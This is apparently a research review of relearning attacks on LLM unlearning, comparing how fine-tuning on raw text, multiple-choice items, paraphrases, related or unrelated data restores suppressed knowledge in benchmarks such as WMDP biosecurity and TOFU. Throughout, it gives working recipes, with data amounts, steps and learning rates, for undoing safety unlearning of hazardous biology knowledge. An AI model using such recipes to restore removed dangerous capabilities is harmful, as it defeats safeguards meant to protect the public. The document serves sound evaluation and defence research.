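| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | RMU | Layered RMU | SimNPO | Layered SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 41 / 45 | 40 / 49 | 47 / 45 | 41 / 35 |
| A | C | 45 / 49 | 50 / 54 | 50 / 54 | 41 / 40 |
| B | A | 41 / 48 | 31 / 44 | 54 / 52 | 42 / 45 |
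| B | C | 46 / 48 | 50 / 54 | 54 / 53 | 40 / 41 |
| C | A | 43 / 50 | 26 / 36 | 52 / 55 | 42 / 47 |
| C | B | 39 / 44 | 34 / 42 | 48 / 44 | 45 / 42 |

With ordinary RMU, raw text recovered more accuracy than multiple choice in all six comparisons, by about 5 points on average. With layered RMU, its advantage was about 10 points when the attacker used a later fold to recover an earlier one, and about 6 points when the attacker used an earlier fold to recover a later one. Raw text therefore helped most where layering had worked best against multiple choice. For instance, fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions from fold C left accuracy on fold A at 26%, about the level of guessing, while fine-tuning on raw text from fold C raised it to 36%. With SimNPO, layered or not, the average difference between the formats was close to zero.

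The choice of format can also change which defence looks better. After fine-tuning on fold A with multiple choice, accuracy on fold B rose from 24% to 41% for ordinary RMU and from 24% to 40% for layered RMU. With raw text, it rose to 45% and 49% respectively. Layered RMU therefore did about as well as ordinary RMU against multiple choice but was 4 points worse against raw text.

The reversal is starker in the experiments with four folds, where Qian and colleagues fine-tuned on the second fold and tested on the first, the direction in which layering should protect. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, ordinary RMU reached 46% and layered RMU only 29%. After fine-tuning on raw text, ordinary RMU reached 47% and layered RMU 51%. An evaluator who saw only the multiple-choice results would have credited layering with a 17-point improvement that disappeared with raw text.

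### The same method on other facts

WMDP is only one of the three datasets, and the other two make the answer less clear. The next table shows how many more points raw text recovered than multiple choice, averaged over the six single-fold comparisons on each dataset. A negative number means that multiple choice recovered more. The "separate vectors" variants push each fold's activations towards a different random vector, whereas ordinary RMU uses one vector for all folds.

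| Suppression method | WMDP | MMLU | Event dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | +4.8 | +12.8 | +2.5 |
| RMU, separate vectors | +11.8 | +11.3 | −6.0 |
| Layered RMU | +8.0 | +11.8 | −0.7 |
| Layered RMU, separate vectors | +8.0 | +15.3 | −2.3 |

Raw text clearly leads on MMLU but not on the event dates. The second row is the most informative because raw text leads by 12 points on WMDP and multiple choice leads by 6 points on the dates, both under the same suppression method. The method alone therefore can't explain which format recovers more.

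The kind of fact being tested may explain part of the difference. For an event date, a prose statement and a multiple-choice item contain almost the same information, an event and a year. WMDP and MMLU items are often about a purpose or a property, and a prose version has to state how the terms are related. Raw text might therefore give the model more information on those datasets. Qian and colleagues didn't test this.

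Another possibility is that raw text taught the model more. Deeb and Roger had split MMLU by broad category, so that learning one category would help little with another. Qian and colleagues split the questions at random, which can put two questions on the same topic into different folds. They also report no control model with the same fine-tuning. Some of the 13 points on MMLU may therefore be new learning, and the same objection applies to some extent to the WMDP figures.

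### Is a five-point difference real?

With three folds, each accuracy in the WMDP table comes from about 245 questions, so the margin of error at an accuracy of 45% is about 6 points. If the two formats had been scored on different questions, the margin for the difference between them would be nearly 9 points, and any single gap of 5 points could be due to chance.

Both formats used the same test questions, however, which reduces the role of chance in the comparison. The remaining uncertainty depends on how many questions the model gets right after one kind of fine-tuning and wrong after the other. Qian and colleagues don't report this number, so suppose it is 49 of the 245 questions, or one in five. The model might get 31 of those right only after raw text and 18 only after multiple choice, a net gain of 13 questions, or 5.3 points, for raw text. The margin of error would be about 5.6 points,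 so a single gap of this size could still easily be chance.

The average over all three folds is more reliable because it draws on all 735 questions. Under the same assumption, its margin of error is about 3.2 points, so the choice of test questions probably does not explain the 4.8-point lead for ordinary RMU. It is even less likely to explain the gaps of about 10 points for layered RMU.

The SimNPO results show that the comparison can depend on which questions are used. Including the runs that used two folds for fine-tuning, the two versions of SimNPO give six comparisons for each test fold. Raw text did worse in all six on fold B and better in five of the six on fold A. The folds were random, so the near-zero average combines small advantages and disadvantages that depend on how the questions were divided. For ordinary RMU, by contrast, raw text did better on every fold.

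These margins account only for the choice of questions. Another training run on the same data could give a different result, and Qian and colleagues give no error bars for their full-sized models. Raw text's lead also shrinks with less recovery data. When Qian and colleagues divided WMDP into four folds and fine-tuned on one, raw text beat multiple choice by only 2.3 points on average for ordinary RMU and did worse in three of twelve comparisons.

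Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions may be able to recover more accuracy than the table shows. For ordinary RMU on WMDP, Qian and colleagues used the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the same model on multiple-choice questions and report recovering most of its lost accuracy. They used four-fifths of their questions for recovery and searched over learning rates, whereas Qian and colleagues used a single learning rate throughout. A stronger multiple-choice attack would have left less room for raw text to do better.

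### Matching the format used for suppression

Feng and colleagues propose that recovery works best when its format matches that of the data that suppressed the knowledge, and that neither raw text nor questions and answers is stronger in itself. Their experiment tests this format-match hypothesis by combining each suppression format with each recovery format.

The two models described earlier were versions of Zephyr. NPO had suppressed one using multiple-choice questions from WMDP's biology section, and RMU had suppressed the other using the section's full documents. The recovery data came from the retain set, not the forgotten material. In both models, recovery tended to need fewer samples when the recovery data had the same format as the data used for suppression.

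The result is suggestive, but Feng and colleagues describe it only in words and a graph. The suppression method also changed along with the suppression format, so either could explain the result. Multiple choice may be better at undoing NPO, and documents better at undoing RMU, whatever format the developer used. Researchers could test this by suppressing one model by NPO with documents and another by RMU with multiple choice. If the format-match hypothesis is right, documents should work best for recovery in the first model and multiple choice in the second.

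Counting samples also favours documents, since a document usually contains many more tokens than a question. This weakens the result for the RMU model, where documents needed fewer samples, but strengthens the result for the NPO model, where multiple-choice items did better despite having less text per sample.

Feng and colleagues describe the formats as different even if they "encode the same information", but it is doubtful that WMDP's questions and documents do. *SHRED* (2026) examined five cybersecurity questions whose correct answers shared a keyword with a document in the forget set. The document contained knowledge relevant to the question in only one case, and the other matches were mostly coincidences of vocabulary. Five cybersecurity questions can't settle the matter for the biology section, but they suggest that comparing WMDP's questions with its documents may mean comparing different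 facts as well as different formats.

Two smaller experiments by Yoon and colleagues partly fill the gap in the crossed design, because both used gradient ascent. In one, they used chat and trivia questions to suppress a Llama 2 model's knowledge of Harry Potter, then tried to recover the answers to ten trivia questions. Paragraphs about Harry Potter had little effect, even though they contained full or partial answers to five of the ten. Trivia questions and answers about other fictional worlds had a strong effect, sometimes raising the score above its level before unlearning.

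In the other experiment, they suppressed Zephyr with biomedical articles and tested it with five questions about a passage on two enzymes. This time prose recovered more. One recovery set kept the structure of the passage but replaced the key terms with unrelated words. Training on it for about 24 steps restored the answers almost to their original level. Training on question-answer pairs modelled on the test questions, but with unrelated content, recovered much less.

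In both cases, more of the knowledge came back when the recovery data had a similar format to the data that had suppressed it, whether that was questions or article-like prose. The method was the same in both, as a test of the format-match hypothesis requires, but the models and facts differed and the tests were tiny. The altered passage may also have done better partly because it kept the name of one enzyme and several phrases from the original sentences, which the question-answer pairs lacked. Shared subject matter can't explain the Harry Potter result, however, because there the text on the right subject did worse.

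### Three explanations for the disagreement

The simplest explanation for a format's success is that it gives the model practice at the test. Such practice may help, but other effects can outweigh it. Fine-tuning on multiple choice teaches a model to read the options and produce a letter, which should help when the test is also multiple choice. Deeb and Roger's comparison and the event-date results fit this explanation. But on WMDP and MMLU, raw text recovered more from RMU models even though the scoring used multiple choice. In Yoon and colleagues' biomedical experiment, practice on questions shaped like the test also did worse than prose.

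Qian and colleagues suggest that raw text repairs a model's internal representations more directly. They expect this to matter most for methods such as RMU, which work by disturbing those representations. The contrast between RMU and SimNPO on WMDP supports this explanation, as does the RMU model's result in the crossed test. But Deeb and Roger found that multiple choice worked best across several methods, and the results on event dates show that raw text doesn't always recover more from RMU models.

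*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* provides another reason for doubt. In one experiment, the attacker fine-tuned each suppressed model so that its activations on some of the forgotten material matched those of the original model. This almost completely restored knowledge suppressed by gradient ascent, which acts on the output. A defence that acted on the representations was much more resistant. Repairing representations can therefore undo output-based suppression too. If raw text only repaired representations, its lack of any advantage against SimNPO would be surprising, although fine-tuning on raw text is far from identical to matching activations.

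The format-match hypothesis explains the crossed test and both of Yoon and colleagues' experiments. It also fits the results for the released RMU model, which Li and colleagues had suppressed with long documents and from which raw text recovered more than questions and answers did. Deeb and Roger's loss comparison is the main evidence against it. They used plain text for suppression, yet multiple choice recovered more than plain text did. Their plain text for recovery was laid out differently from the text used for suppression, so one could argue that neither format truly matched. That argument narrows the hypothesis, because matching prose with prose would not be enough.

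*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also offers a mechanism that could produce such an effect, although it didn't compare formats. It breaks the model's activations on the forget set into components, ordered by how much they vary across the text. Unlearning mostly changes the components that vary most, and fine-tuning mostly reverses those same changes. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses in component k is

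Recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

where σ_k² is the variance of component k, T is the number of training steps and c is a positive constant. If c · σ_k² is 0.5, ten steps reverse about 99% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of that variance, they reverse about 5%.

The derivation assumes that the recovery data varies along the same components as the forget set, which may not hold if the formats differ. If a component varies a lot across articles but only a tenth as much across multiple-choice items, ten steps on multiple choice would reverse about 39% of the change instead of 99%. More training would make up the difference, which is consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding that a mismatch raised the number of samples needed. It could also help explain why Deeb and Roger recovered so much with mismatched formats, since they trained on hundreds of facts for several passes.

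*Autolearn* (2026) compared training on raw documents with training on question-answer pairs. Raw text better preserved what the model already knew, while question-answer pairs were better at adding new facts. After question-answer training, the model had a 54% success rate on one answer it had almost never produced before.

If this carried over to suppressed models, raw text might recover old knowledge while teaching relatively little that is new. But question-answer training might recover more, because in the same experiment it produced its largest gains on facts the model had already partly learned, and a suppressed fact may be in a similar state. None of the models in that experiment had undergone unlearning, so the results don't show which format would recover more from a suppressed model.

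### What recent defences have resisted

The answer matters most for new defences that seem to work. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* suppressed WMDP knowledge with three short statements per question, then fine-tuned on four-fifths of this forget set. With its best method, accuracy on the held-out biology questions was 26.4%, compared with 64.0% before unlearning. *RepSelect* (2026) similarly suppresses knowledge with three paraphrases of each WMDP question, fine-tunes on the paraphrases for half the questions and scores the other half as multiple choice.

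If the format-match hypothesis is right, these tests are demanding, because the recovery data has the same format as the suppression data. But they don't show how the defences would respond to articles or multiple-choice items. Layered RMU also kept accuracy near chance in some multiple-choice tests, until fine-tuning on raw text raised it by 10 points or more.

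## Does recovery depend on shared topic or shared wording?

Recovery data can share the suppressed material's topic, its wording or both. Researchers first attributed recovery to a shared topic. A later experiment tried to separate the two and found that shared wording mattered more, but its forget set was unusually repetitive, and other evidence only partly supports the finding.

### Recovery from related text

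Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed that harmless text can restore suppressed content it doesn't contain, an effect they call benign relearning. They suppressed the biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge tested by WMDP in two open models, using gradient ascent and four other methods. They then fine-tuned the models on general background about the subjects of 15 WMDP questions, after filtering out anything that answered the test questions. Each model answered 70 questions without seeing the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. After gradient ascent the average grade was 1.27. Recovery fine-tuning raised it to 6.2, close to the grade before unlearning.

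Part of this rise may be restored fluency. The grade reflects how well a reply addresses the question, and the gradient-ascent model often just repeated fragments of words, so almost any coherent paragraph would have scored better. Multiple-choice accuracy is less open to this objection. Hu and colleagues used it to compare several kinds of recovery data after gradient ascent:

| Recovery data | Accuracy on WMDP |
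|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| Related text in German | 43.8% |
| Related text in English | 47.8% |

The German text produced 83% of the English text's gain. Apart from names and technical terms, German prose shares little wording with the English papers in the forget set, so this is good evidence that the subject matters. The comparison with gibberish is weaker because gibberish differs from the related text in more than its subject. Fine-tuning on fluent prose about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would have shown whether the model needed text on the right subject or only text in a real language.

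For RMU, the amount of recovery depended heavily on how it was measured. Fine-tuning on related text raised the model's multiple-choice accuracy from 31% to 48%, close to the original 52%, but raised the score for its written answers only from 1.89 to 2.24.

Two other experiments gave similar results. In the first, a Llama 2 model that had memorised and then unlearned passages from a Harry Potter novel was fine-tuned on general facts about the main characters. Its completions moved back towards the exact text. In the second, on the TOFU benchmark, Hu and colleagues used recovery data that named only one book by each forgotten author. When the suppression had been light, the model could then name another of the author's books in more than 70% of cases. A model that had learned only from the recovery data could name none of these other books.

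They attribute these results to associations that survive unlearning. To test this, they fine-tuned a model on lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then suppressed the lists of male names. In the recovery data, each list ended at "Anthony". As the model relearned "Anthony", it also became more likely to write "Mark", which never appeared in the recovery data. When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the longest fine-tuning run restored it every time. When it had appeared three times, the same run restored it in 23% of cases, and when it had appeared only once, the run never restored it.

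Sharing a key word was not enough in this setting, though. Japanese text that ended in "Anthony" restored the pair in only 9% of cases, the same as gibberish, while lists of English female names restored it in 20%. The lists of female names contained neither word of the pair but had the same layout as the forgotten lists.

### Same authors or same question

In most of these experiments, the related text shared more than a topic with the forgotten material. The background text for WMDP, for example, was explanatory prose, like the research papers in the forget set. To separate the effects of topic and wording, Yoon and colleagues ran the TOFU experiment introduced earlier, in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to forget ten authors. The test questions gave details such as an author's date and place of birth and asked for the full name. The same-author recovery set contained other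 questions about those ten authors. The same-question set contained questions asking for the full names of authors the model was supposed to remember.

They measured how closely the wording matched with edit distance, d, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Dividing by the length of the longer string and subtracting from one gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

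Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) ÷ max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

For instance, "Who wrote Emma?" and "Who wrote Dune?" are each 15 characters long and differ by four substitutions, so their similarity is 1 − 4/15, or 0.73. "Who wrote Emma?" and "Is Emma long?" are about the same book, but turning one into the other takes 12 edits, so their similarity is 1 − 12/15, or 0.20.

The average similarity to the target questions, over all pairs of sentences, was 0.2349 for the same-author set and 0.4513 for the same-question set. Even unrelated strings share some characters by chance. "Lorem ipsum" filler scored 0.18 against Harry Potter questions, so the same-author set's score of 0.23 probably indicates very little shared wording.

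The same-question set recovered more names with all three suppression methods they tried: gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB alternates between pushing the model away from its original outputs on the forget set and keeping it close to them on the retain set. It suppressed the names sooner than the other two methods did, yet the same-question data brought them back completely. The same-author set, as noted earlier, recovered nothing after 50 steps of gradient ascent. In one set of runs, the share of names recovered was:

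| Recovery steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same question |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The test covered only ten authors, so each name counts for ten percentage points. Even so, if neither recovery set had an advantage, there would be only about a 1 in 64 chance of seven names returning with one set and none with the other. Two other scoring methods, similarity of meaning and GPT-4o's judgement, gave almost the same pattern.

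Neither recovery set taught the answers. Yoon and colleagues gave both sets to a control model that had never seen the ten authors, and it produced none of the names at any point. This result is particularly informative for the same-author set because that set is full of the missing names. For example, the answer to a question about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born repeats his name and gives the city.

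That example also shows that the two sets differ in more than wording. The same-author questions give a name and ask for a fact, which is the reverse of the test. The same-question set gives practice in going from facts to a name, as the test requires, and uses the same kind of fact. Its success could therefore come from shared phrasing, from the shared task of naming an author, or from both. A third recovery set, with questions asking for other authors' names in completely different words, would have helped separate these explanations.

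Recovery also depends on what the test asks for. Hu and colleagues recovered TOFU facts with data about the same authors, but their test questions supplied the author's name and one title and asked for other titles. The recovery data had just trained the model on that name and title. In Yoon and colleagues' test, the name was the missing answer, so training the model to respond to it helped little.

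### How a stock phrase can bring back a name

Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to how TOFU's answers are written. Many of the target answers begin with a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", and end with a name. The researchers call the words of the phrase "template tokens" and the words of the name "keyword tokens".

First, unlearning lowers the probability of every token in the answer. The stock phrase recurs across answers, so training pushes its probability down repeatedly, while each name gets far less of this pressure.

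Second, the phrase therefore loses more probability than the names. They track this with a ratio:

Loss ratio = average loss on template tokens ÷ average loss on keyword tokens

A ratio of 1 would mean that unlearning had suppressed both equally. Under ordinary unlearning, the ratio kept rising.

Third, a language model generates text from left to right. If it can't begin the answer in the usual way, it generates other text and never reaches the point where the name would be the likely next word.

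Fourth, fine-tuning on name questions about other authors makes the stock phrase probable again. The model starts its answer normally, and the name follows.

Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. The probability of the whole answer is

P(answer | question) = P(phrase | question) × P(name | question and phrase)

Suppose both factors start at 0.9, so the model gives the full answer with probability 0.81. Unlearning then cuts the first factor, for the phrase, to 0.001 and the second, for the name, only to 0.6. The probability of the full answer falls to 0.0006, and the author seems forgotten. If the phrase and the name were one token each, the ratio of their losses would be 6.9 ÷ 0.51, or about 14. Recovery data that restores only the phrase factor to 0.9 raises the probability of the full answer to 0.54, even though the data contains no information about the author.

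The best evidence for this account comes from a prompting experiment that used no fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues gave the suppressed model each question along with the opening words of the answer. The model completed about 90% of the answers with the right name, even at stages of unlearning where it rarely produced the name unaided. The weights clearly still held most of the names, but the model usually failed to begin the answer in a way that led to them.

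They also compared the recovery sets inside the suppressed model. The same-question set was much closer to the target questions than the same-author set was, both in the model's internal activations and in the gradients the data produced. The gradients matter because a small training step of size η on the recovery data changes the loss on the target questions by about

Δ Loss(target) ≈ −η · (g_recovery · g_target)

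where g_recovery and g_target are the gradients of the two losses. When the gradients point the same way, each step on one set also lowers the loss on the other. This is weaker support than the completion test, because the target loss covers the stock phrase as well as the name. Two sets of answers that share a phrase should have similar gradients whether or not any name comes back.

This mechanism resembles the one in the "Anthony Mark" experiment. In both, unlearning made a sequence of words improbable but left the link from the earlier words to the later ones intact, so recovery data that restored the earlier words brought back the rest. The earlier words were part of the content in one case and a stock phrase in the other. If recovery generally works this way, the best recovery data restores the text leading up to the answer. That could be text on the same subject for one forget set and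 similarly worded text for another.

### Rewording the forget set

If uniform wording makes the names easy to recover, a developer could vary the wording before unlearning. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the target questions in many styles. In one version, the speaker mentions that a geology writer was born in Karachi on a certain day and asks whether the reader happens to know the name. They discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to another version, and left the answers unchanged. The similarity between the forget questions and the same-question recovery set fell from 0.4513 to 0.2241.

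They then suppressed the names with gradient ascent on the reworded questions and fine-tuned on the same-question set as before. Recovery was slower and weaker, and after 50 steps of unlearning no names returned. Questions reworded by Llama 3 8B, a smaller open model, worked nearly as well.

Unlearning with the reworded questions also did less damage to the rest of the model. Its answers about authors it was supposed to keep scored 0.41 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions. In the main experiment, then, ordinary gradient ascent had badly damaged the model's answers about nearly all authors. The same-question set came from the authors it was supposed to keep, so fine-tuning on that set may have repaired a general ability to answer name questions, including those about the forgotten authors. This is compatible with the stock-phrase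 account, but it would mean the result was partly due to crude unlearning.

Two explanations could account for the missing recovery after rewording. Unlearning may have suppressed the names themselves more deeply, or the recovery data may simply have stopped matching the forget set. The experiment covers only half of the combinations needed to tell them apart:

| Wording of the forget questions | Recovery questions in the original wording | Recovery questions in the new wordings |
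|---|---|---|
| Original | Names returned | Not tested |
| New | No names returned after 50 unlearning steps | Not tested |

The bottom right cell is the important one because it shows whether name questions about other authors, written in the new styles, restored the forgotten names. If they did, rewording would only have changed which data an evaluator needs to recover them.

Some evidence points to deeper suppression. The loss ratio settled near 1, as expected if unlearning affects the names as much as the phrase. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening words of the answer, the model's accuracy on the names fell from about 90% to 30% after 25 steps of unlearning, and later to zero. They had not changed the answers, so those opening words still matched the ones in the forget set. A mismatch in wording alone therefore does not explain the result, although other recovery data might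 still have brought the names back.

In the original experiment, recovery data that copied the forget set's wording but asked about other facts recovered most of the names, while data that matched only the topic, with questions about the same authors, recovered none. Failing to recover anything with data that matches the wording is therefore more informative than failing with data that matches only the topic. But an evaluator has this advantage only if they know what wording the developer used. If the developer unlearned the model on reworded questions, the standard TOFU question no longer copies the forget set, and a low score could mean either deeper suppression or the wrong recovery data.

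A low recovery score is much weaker evidence of erasure when the fine-tuning data doesn't copy the forget set's wording. An evaluator who used only same-author questions would have measured zero recovery after 50 steps of gradient ascent and might have concluded that the names were erased. Adding more topics, from closely related to distant, might not have exposed the mistake. Outside evaluators often can't see the forget set, so they have to try several wordings and report the highest recovery.

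### Does rewording help elsewhere?

Two other studies are less encouraging about rewording as a defence. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, compared three kinds of forget data: the exact text a model had learned its facts from, one new wording of each fact, and several new wordings. They used extended versions of TOFU and of another dataset about fictitious people. They suppressed the facts with either gradient ascent or task vectors. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget data, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model.

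Their main score measures how selectively a model forgets as unlearning gets stronger. Higher is better, and 0.5 means the model loses the knowledge it should keep as fast as the knowledge it should forget. Across their 16 comparisons, using several new wordings instead of one raised the score by only 0.03 on average, and by at most 0.01 on the TOFU-based data. They didn't test recovery, so rewording might still have made the suppression last longer.

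In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested recovery after unlearning with paraphrases. They made a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model forget the answers to 100 questions, learned in pretraining, about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The forget set included five paraphrases of each question. For scoring, they used different paraphrases and counted a fact as remembered if the model answered any of them correctly, with or without unrelated questions and answers placed in front.

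They then fine-tuned on one of two recovery sets, either general-knowledge questions unrelated to the five topics or questions about neighbouring events, such as the Apollo 11 mission for the Challenger disaster, in a similar style to the forget questions. The table shows the percentage of facts targeted for forgetting that the models recalled. KL-Div and JensUn both train a model towards a fixed refusal, but JensUn, which Singh and colleagues propose, uses a bounded loss that disturbs the rest of the model less.

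| Suppression method | After unlearning | After unrelated questions | After neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL-Div | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Paraphrasing the forget set didn't protect the models suppressed with gradient difference or KL-Div. It may have helped a little, but we can't tell, because Singh and colleagues didn't run the same recovery test on models unlearned without paraphrases. They compared forget sets with and without paraphrases before recovery, with the same amount of training, and found that paraphrases made little difference to how well most methods forgot. Yoon and colleagues had reported that rewording made forgetting faster.

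The paraphrases may explain part of the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues chose rewrites with very different structures, whereas Singh and colleagues asked a small model for grammatical, unique rewordings and don't report filtering them for structure. Either way, the stock-phrase mechanism doesn't explain the results well. The answers in this dataset are single names, dates, places or short phrases, so they contain little stock phrasing for unlearning to suppress or recovery data to restore. Yet half the facts still came back after unlearning with gradient difference. Something broader must have been suppressing them, perhaps a general reluctance to answer short factual questions.

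The table also shows the risk of choosing recovery data by topic or wording alone. After 200 steps, JensUn looks highly resistant to recovery with unrelated questions (3%) but much less so with neighbouring ones (23%). The neighbouring questions were closer to the forget set in both subject and style, so the difference could be due to subject, style or both. After 400 steps, the gap had disappeared. Even fine-tuning on the forgotten questions from two of the five topics recovered only 9 of 60 answers on the other three.

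### Paraphrases as recovery data

Paraphrases can also serve as recovery data, under the same rule as in the split test. If the suppressed fact is the founding date of the fictional Tarn Hill seed library, any paraphrase of that fact still states the date.

The sentence "Combe End owes its seed library to Ilse Varrow, who set it up in 1987" states a different fact in new words, so it varies the wording without teaching the date.

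The *RepSelect* test follows this rule, but its recovery and suppression paraphrases come from the same collection, so it doesn't show what happens when the evaluator's wording is new to the model. The German text comes closer to such a test. It carried general knowledge about the right subject in wording far from the forget set's, and it restored most of what the English text did. If recovery data had to copy the wording, the effect should have been much smaller.

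### How far the TOFU result carries

TOFU is close to the most favorable setting for finding an effect of wording, because GPT-4 wrote its questions to a pattern and the model sees each fact in only one phrasing. Facts from pretraining usually appear in many phrasings. Wu and colleagues found that when a model had learned each fact from several paraphrases, later unlearning was at least as selective in 44 of 48 comparisons. A weakness tied to one fixed phrasing may therefore be less common in knowledge from pretraining.

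The models were small and are now old, so the results don't show how a large current model would respond. Besides Llama 2, Yoon and colleagues tried Phi-1.5, which is even smaller, and same-question data again restored the names. They had to choose new test questions for Phi-1.5 because it couldn't answer the original ones even before unlearning.

Edit distance is also a crude measure of wording. In the earlier example, the shortest way of turning "Who wrote Emma?" into "Is Emma long?" doesn't line up the two Emmas, because the name has moved. Two strings also can't score above 0.5 if one is twice as long as the other. The same-author answers are often long, which probably lowered their score.

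Yoon and colleagues also checked two measures based on grammar, and the same-question set was closer to the target by both. It scored 0.64 against 0.34 when they compared sequences of parts of speech, and 0.50 against 0.15 when they compared sentence structure. They then used each of the three measures to pick the 190 most similar training examples, and after 50 steps of unlearning all three selections restored 60% or 70% of the names. But the selections may have overlapped heavily, because TOFU's name questions are so alike that any sensible measure would pick them. The results show that the finding doesn't depend on edit distance, but they don't show which kind of similarity matters.

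In their Harry Potter experiment, trivia about other fictional worlds restored more knowledge than prose about Harry Potter did, which extends the result to knowledge from pretraining. However, they chose the ten test questions for their uniform phrasing, and the recovery questions mirrored them almost one for one. Questions about Harry Potter's birthday and signature spell had counterparts about Frodo Baggins's birthday and Gandalf's signature spell. The two recovery sets also differed in format. The experiment therefore shows that closely matched questions can restore more knowledge than text on the right subject, but it separates wording from topic less cleanly than TOFU does.

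In TOFU, the forget set and the test use the same wording to ask for names, so recovery data that copies one also copies the other. The biomedical experiment separates the two, because the model unlearned articles but was tested on questions. There, training on an altered copy of a forgotten passage recovered more than training on copies of the test questions. An evaluator who matches recovery data to the benchmark's questions may therefore be copying the wrong text.

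However, the enzyme's name and the phrases the altered passage kept, such as "occurs exclusively in male", belong to the topic as much as to the sentence pattern. Restoring them could have brought back the rest of the sentence, just as "Anthony" brought back "Mark". Replacing the enzyme's name as well would show how much of the recovery came from the pattern alone.

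## Can unrelated data restore a suppressed capability?

Training on unrelated data restores some suppressed capabilities but not others. In one study, 200 training steps on Wikipedia text returned two unlearned models to their original scores on WMDP's biology questions. In two other studies, training on Wikipedia text left unlearned models far below their original scores, even though one of those studies used RMU, an unlearning method that the first study had found easy to undo.

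The answer matters in practice because companies often fine-tune models on ordinary data and might undo unlearning by accident. It also matters for evaluation, because a model that recovers suppressed facts after fine-tuning on text that contains none of them can't have learned them from that text.

### Ten biology papers

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning on ten "unrelated" examples undid most of the effect of the unlearning method RMU. Zephyr-7B answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly before unlearning and 29.9% afterwards. Fine-tuning raised this to 61.6% and changed the model's MMLU score by less than two points.

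The supposedly unrelated texts were close to the forgotten material in both subject and format. They came from WMDP's retain set for biology, which shares no documents with the forget set but covers the same science. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi et al., 2026) describes this retain set as non-hazardous papers on virology and biology. One of the papers is about drug treatments for hairy cell leukaemia. The format was similar because the developers of RMU had also used research papers to suppress the knowledge.

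Even so, ten papers can't have taught the model what it regained. Łucki and colleagues cut each text off at 1,024 tokens, so the model saw at most about 10,000 tokens, repeated three times. The gain of 31.7 points corresponds to about 400 of the 1,273 questions, and a few pages on permitted subjects don't contain that many answers. The experiment is good evidence that RMU had hidden the knowledge, but it doesn't show that text will reveal it regardless of its subject.

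Two other models, one suppressed with NPO and the other with direct preference optimisation (DPO), also recovered, though less completely. DPO here trained the model to prefer a refusal over the right answer. Łucki and colleagues had suppressed both models with multiple-choice questions, so they used the same format, on permitted biology, to recover them. Fine-tuning on ten questions raised the NPO model from 29.5% to 52.7% and the DPO model from 27.9% to 57.0%. With 1,000 samples, all three models recovered fully.

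Data from the forget set was not much more effective. Five samples raised the RMU model to 62.4%, the DPO model to 57.3% and the NPO model to 47.4%. Łucki and colleagues also tried WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles much less related to the forgotten subject, but show those results only in a graph.

### Wikipedia text

McKinney and colleagues tested WikiText on three unlearned versions of Zephyr, all of which scored about 30% on the biology questions. One was made with RMU and another with ELM, which trains the model to give harmless, fluent text when the forbidden subject comes up. The third was made with their own method, K-FADE, which takes a few large steps away from the forget set, each chosen to change the model's output on retained text as little as possible.

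They then trained all the weights for 200 steps, with eight passages per step. The RMU and ELM models returned to their original scores. The K-FADE model was the most resistant to training on WikiText, but it recovered when they trained it on the permitted biology papers instead.

*Beyond Forgetting* reports the opposite result for close relatives of RMU. These variants add a vector to the original activations for forbidden text. The vector is either random or represents a concept such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. Fine-tuning on a small number of biology papers, from either the forget set or the permitted collection, restored the knowledge, but fine-tuning on 5 to 1,000 WikiText texts did not.

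Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, also found little recovery. They used WikiText to fine-tune models that had been suppressed with RMU, NPO and several related methods, and the models' accuracy stayed "substantially below" that of the original.

The table compares these tests by accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original models all scored about 64%. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them.

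| Study | Suppression | Recovery data | Amount of data | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | RMU | Permitted biology papers | 10 texts | LoRA, 30 steps, learning rate 0.0002 | 30% to 62% |
| Łucki and colleagues | NPO | Permitted biology questions | 10 questions | LoRA, 30 steps, 0.0002 | 30% to 53% |
| McKinney and colleagues | RMU and ELM | WikiText | 1,600 passages | All weights, 200 steps, 0.00001 | Full recovery |
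| McKinney and colleagues | K-FADE | WikiText | 1,600 passages | All weights, 200 steps, 0.00001 | Most resistant of the three |
| McKinney and colleagues | K-FADE | Permitted biology papers | 1,600 passages | All weights, 200 steps, 0.00001 | Recovered |
| *Beyond Forgetting* | Added vectors | WikiText | 5 to 1,000 texts | LoRA, 15 to 3,000 steps, 0.0002 | No recovery |
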